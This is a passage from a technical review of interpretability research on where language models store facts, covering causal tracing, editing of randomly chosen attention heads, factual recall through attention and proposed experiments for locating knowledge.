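Later studies found that tracing can't reliably pinpoint the single layer where a fact is stored. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the trace for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris peaked in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The weights were the same each time, so the fact can't have moved. Still, across facts and wordings, the peaks tended to fall in a similar region of the model.

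That region is fairly consistent across models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including two that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, MLPs had most of the effect at the end of the subject's name in the early to middle layers, and attention had most of the effect at the answer position in later layers. A gradient-based method and MLP ablation also pointed to the early site.

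Researchers therefore still use tracing to choose which range of layers to edit, though some now check or qualify the choice. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compared eight ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. *Moir* (2026) also used tracing to choose its layers, but cautioned that the MLP weights in those layers "do not store facts in isolation".

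### Editing randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the corresponding question about heads. They studied truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a stored fact, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. An earlier study had trained simple classifiers, called probes, on head outputs to find the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each of these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful.

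Wang and Veitch first repeated that experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probed heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the result passed an ordinary random control. But the added vectors came from the same activations as the probes, which may have put the random heads at a disadvantage.

They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, and the edit could write only through the chosen heads. In each layer, it added

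(a · o) · W b

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer side by side, W is the output matrix, and a and b are learned. The vector b is zero outside the chosen heads.

With these edits, the 16 probed heads did about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all layers, but the random sets often did just as well. This makes the probed heads' success much weaker evidence that truthfulness is located there. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched full fine-tuning, although none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would do the same, although with only 24 tests the true number could be between about 70 and 430.

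The edits are not entirely confined to one head. The vector b restricts where an edit writes, but a can read from every head in the layer, so the edit's strength can depend on information outside the chosen head. Even so, the experiment shows that a successful edit at a head isn't evidence that the head originally produced the behaviour, because with enough training an edit can add something new in many places.

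The probed heads did keep a small advantage when the model was tested on the probabilities it assigned to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model represents as true than with what it writes, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

### The case for storage in heads

Heads could still store facts. Most knowledge editing changes only MLP weights, and *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) notes that editing research has largely neglected attention's role in storage.

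The strongest evidence for heads comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Using about 1,200 facts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt in a few adjacent layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, most strongly in earlier layers.

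"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes three steps in recalling a fact. Early MLPs add information about the subject at the last token of its name, the relation (such as "is owned by") reaches the end of the prompt, and later attention layers extract the answer from the enriched subject. The paper reports this extraction in about 70% of predictions. The heads that perform it often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so they do more than copy an answer already present in the subject's representation.

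A researcher can look for such a link without running a prompt, by computing

T(subject, answer) = u(answer) · W_O · W_V · e(subject),

where e is the subject's embedding and u is the answer's unembedding vector. If a head gives a much higher value for Poland and Warsaw than for Poland and other capitals, its matrices contain that association. This would be a useful test for the memory head in Pythia-1.4B.

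Heads also have enough room to store many facts. The premise behind ROME, that any matrix can work as a memory for pairs of keys and values, applies just as well to a head's value and output matrices. To store pairs of a key k_i and a value v_i, set

W_O · W_V = Σ_i v_i · (W_V k_i)ᵀ · W_V.

For key k_j, this returns v_j scaled by the squared length of W_V k_j, plus some of every other value whose compressed key overlaps with W_V k_j. In GPT-2 XL, the stream has 1,600 numbers and each head compresses it to 64. Suppose a head stores 1,000 pairs of random unit vectors and W_V is a suitably scaled random matrix. The right answer gets a score of about 1 on average, while each wrong answer typically scores within about 0.16 of zero. The highest of the 999 wrong scores would be around 0.5, so the right answer would nearly always score highest. Real subjects and answers are more alike than random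 vectors, which would lower the capacity, but a head's small size is no reason to think it can't store facts.

Token boundaries cause more difficulty. GPT-J splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", and the embedding of "le" doesn't give a head enough information to identify the tower, so earlier layers first have to combine the name's tokens. Geva and colleagues measured what share of the 50 words most strongly represented at the subject were related to it. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J, but it rose to nearly 50% in later layers. Early MLPs contributed most of this increase.

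Storage may therefore be divided between MLPs and heads. An MLP could turn the name into a representation of the tower, which a particular head's weights then convert to "Seattle". Neither would contain the whole fact, so asking which of them stores it would be misleading.

Some heads, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls "subject heads", also extract the same attributes of a subject whatever the question is. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still adds to the logit of "basketball". A comparison with a prompt about Jordan's sport would give the head almost no share of the change in that logit, because the head writes "basketball" both times. A comparison with a prompt about an athlete from another sport could give it a large share. The share thus depends on whether the prompts differ in subject or in relation, even though the head's weights are the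 same.

### Tests that bear on storage

Copying a head's weights tests whether the head stores knowledge more directly than copying its outputs does, because the outputs also depend on what other components added to the head's input. The token-by-token weight swaps with film casts were a test of this kind for newly learned facts, but they swapped whole attention layers rather than single heads. If copying weights doesn't transfer a fact, those weights may still store it, because the fact may also depend on another part that the receiving model lacks.

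Edits are informative when a researcher checks what else they change. In the Space Needle example, reversing the sign of the head's output would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, but also the Eiffel Tower in Seattle. Changing one entry in the MLP would change only the model's answer for the Space Needle. An edit that affects a single fact in every wording, and leaves similar facts unchanged, must act somewhere that distinguishes that fact from the others. But the edit may have written something new there, as the GPT-J and Alpaca-7B results show. To support a claim that the fact was originally stored there, a researcher should show that removing a link at that place makes the old answer unavailable, not just less likely than a new one.

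Retraining a model after disabling heads can show whether those heads stored the knowledge. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 multiple-choice questions about unrelated facts correctly, and disabling a few heads reduces this to 25%, the level of guessing. The researcher keeps the heads disabled, trains the model briefly on 100 of the questions and tests it on the other 100. The training contains no information about the facts being tested, so if accuracy on them returns to 55%, most of the knowledge must have survived in the rest of the model. The disabled heads would then have handled retrieval, routing or format. Applying the same training to a model that never learned the facts would show how much of the gain comes from better guessing.

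If accuracy stays at 25%, the result is less clear, because the heads may have stored the facts, or the model may store them elsewhere and have no other route from them to the answer. Backup heads can supply such a route in some tasks, but a model may not have them for every fact. Copying the removed heads' weights into a related model that lacks the facts would help distinguish the two explanations, if the models use the same internal coordinates.
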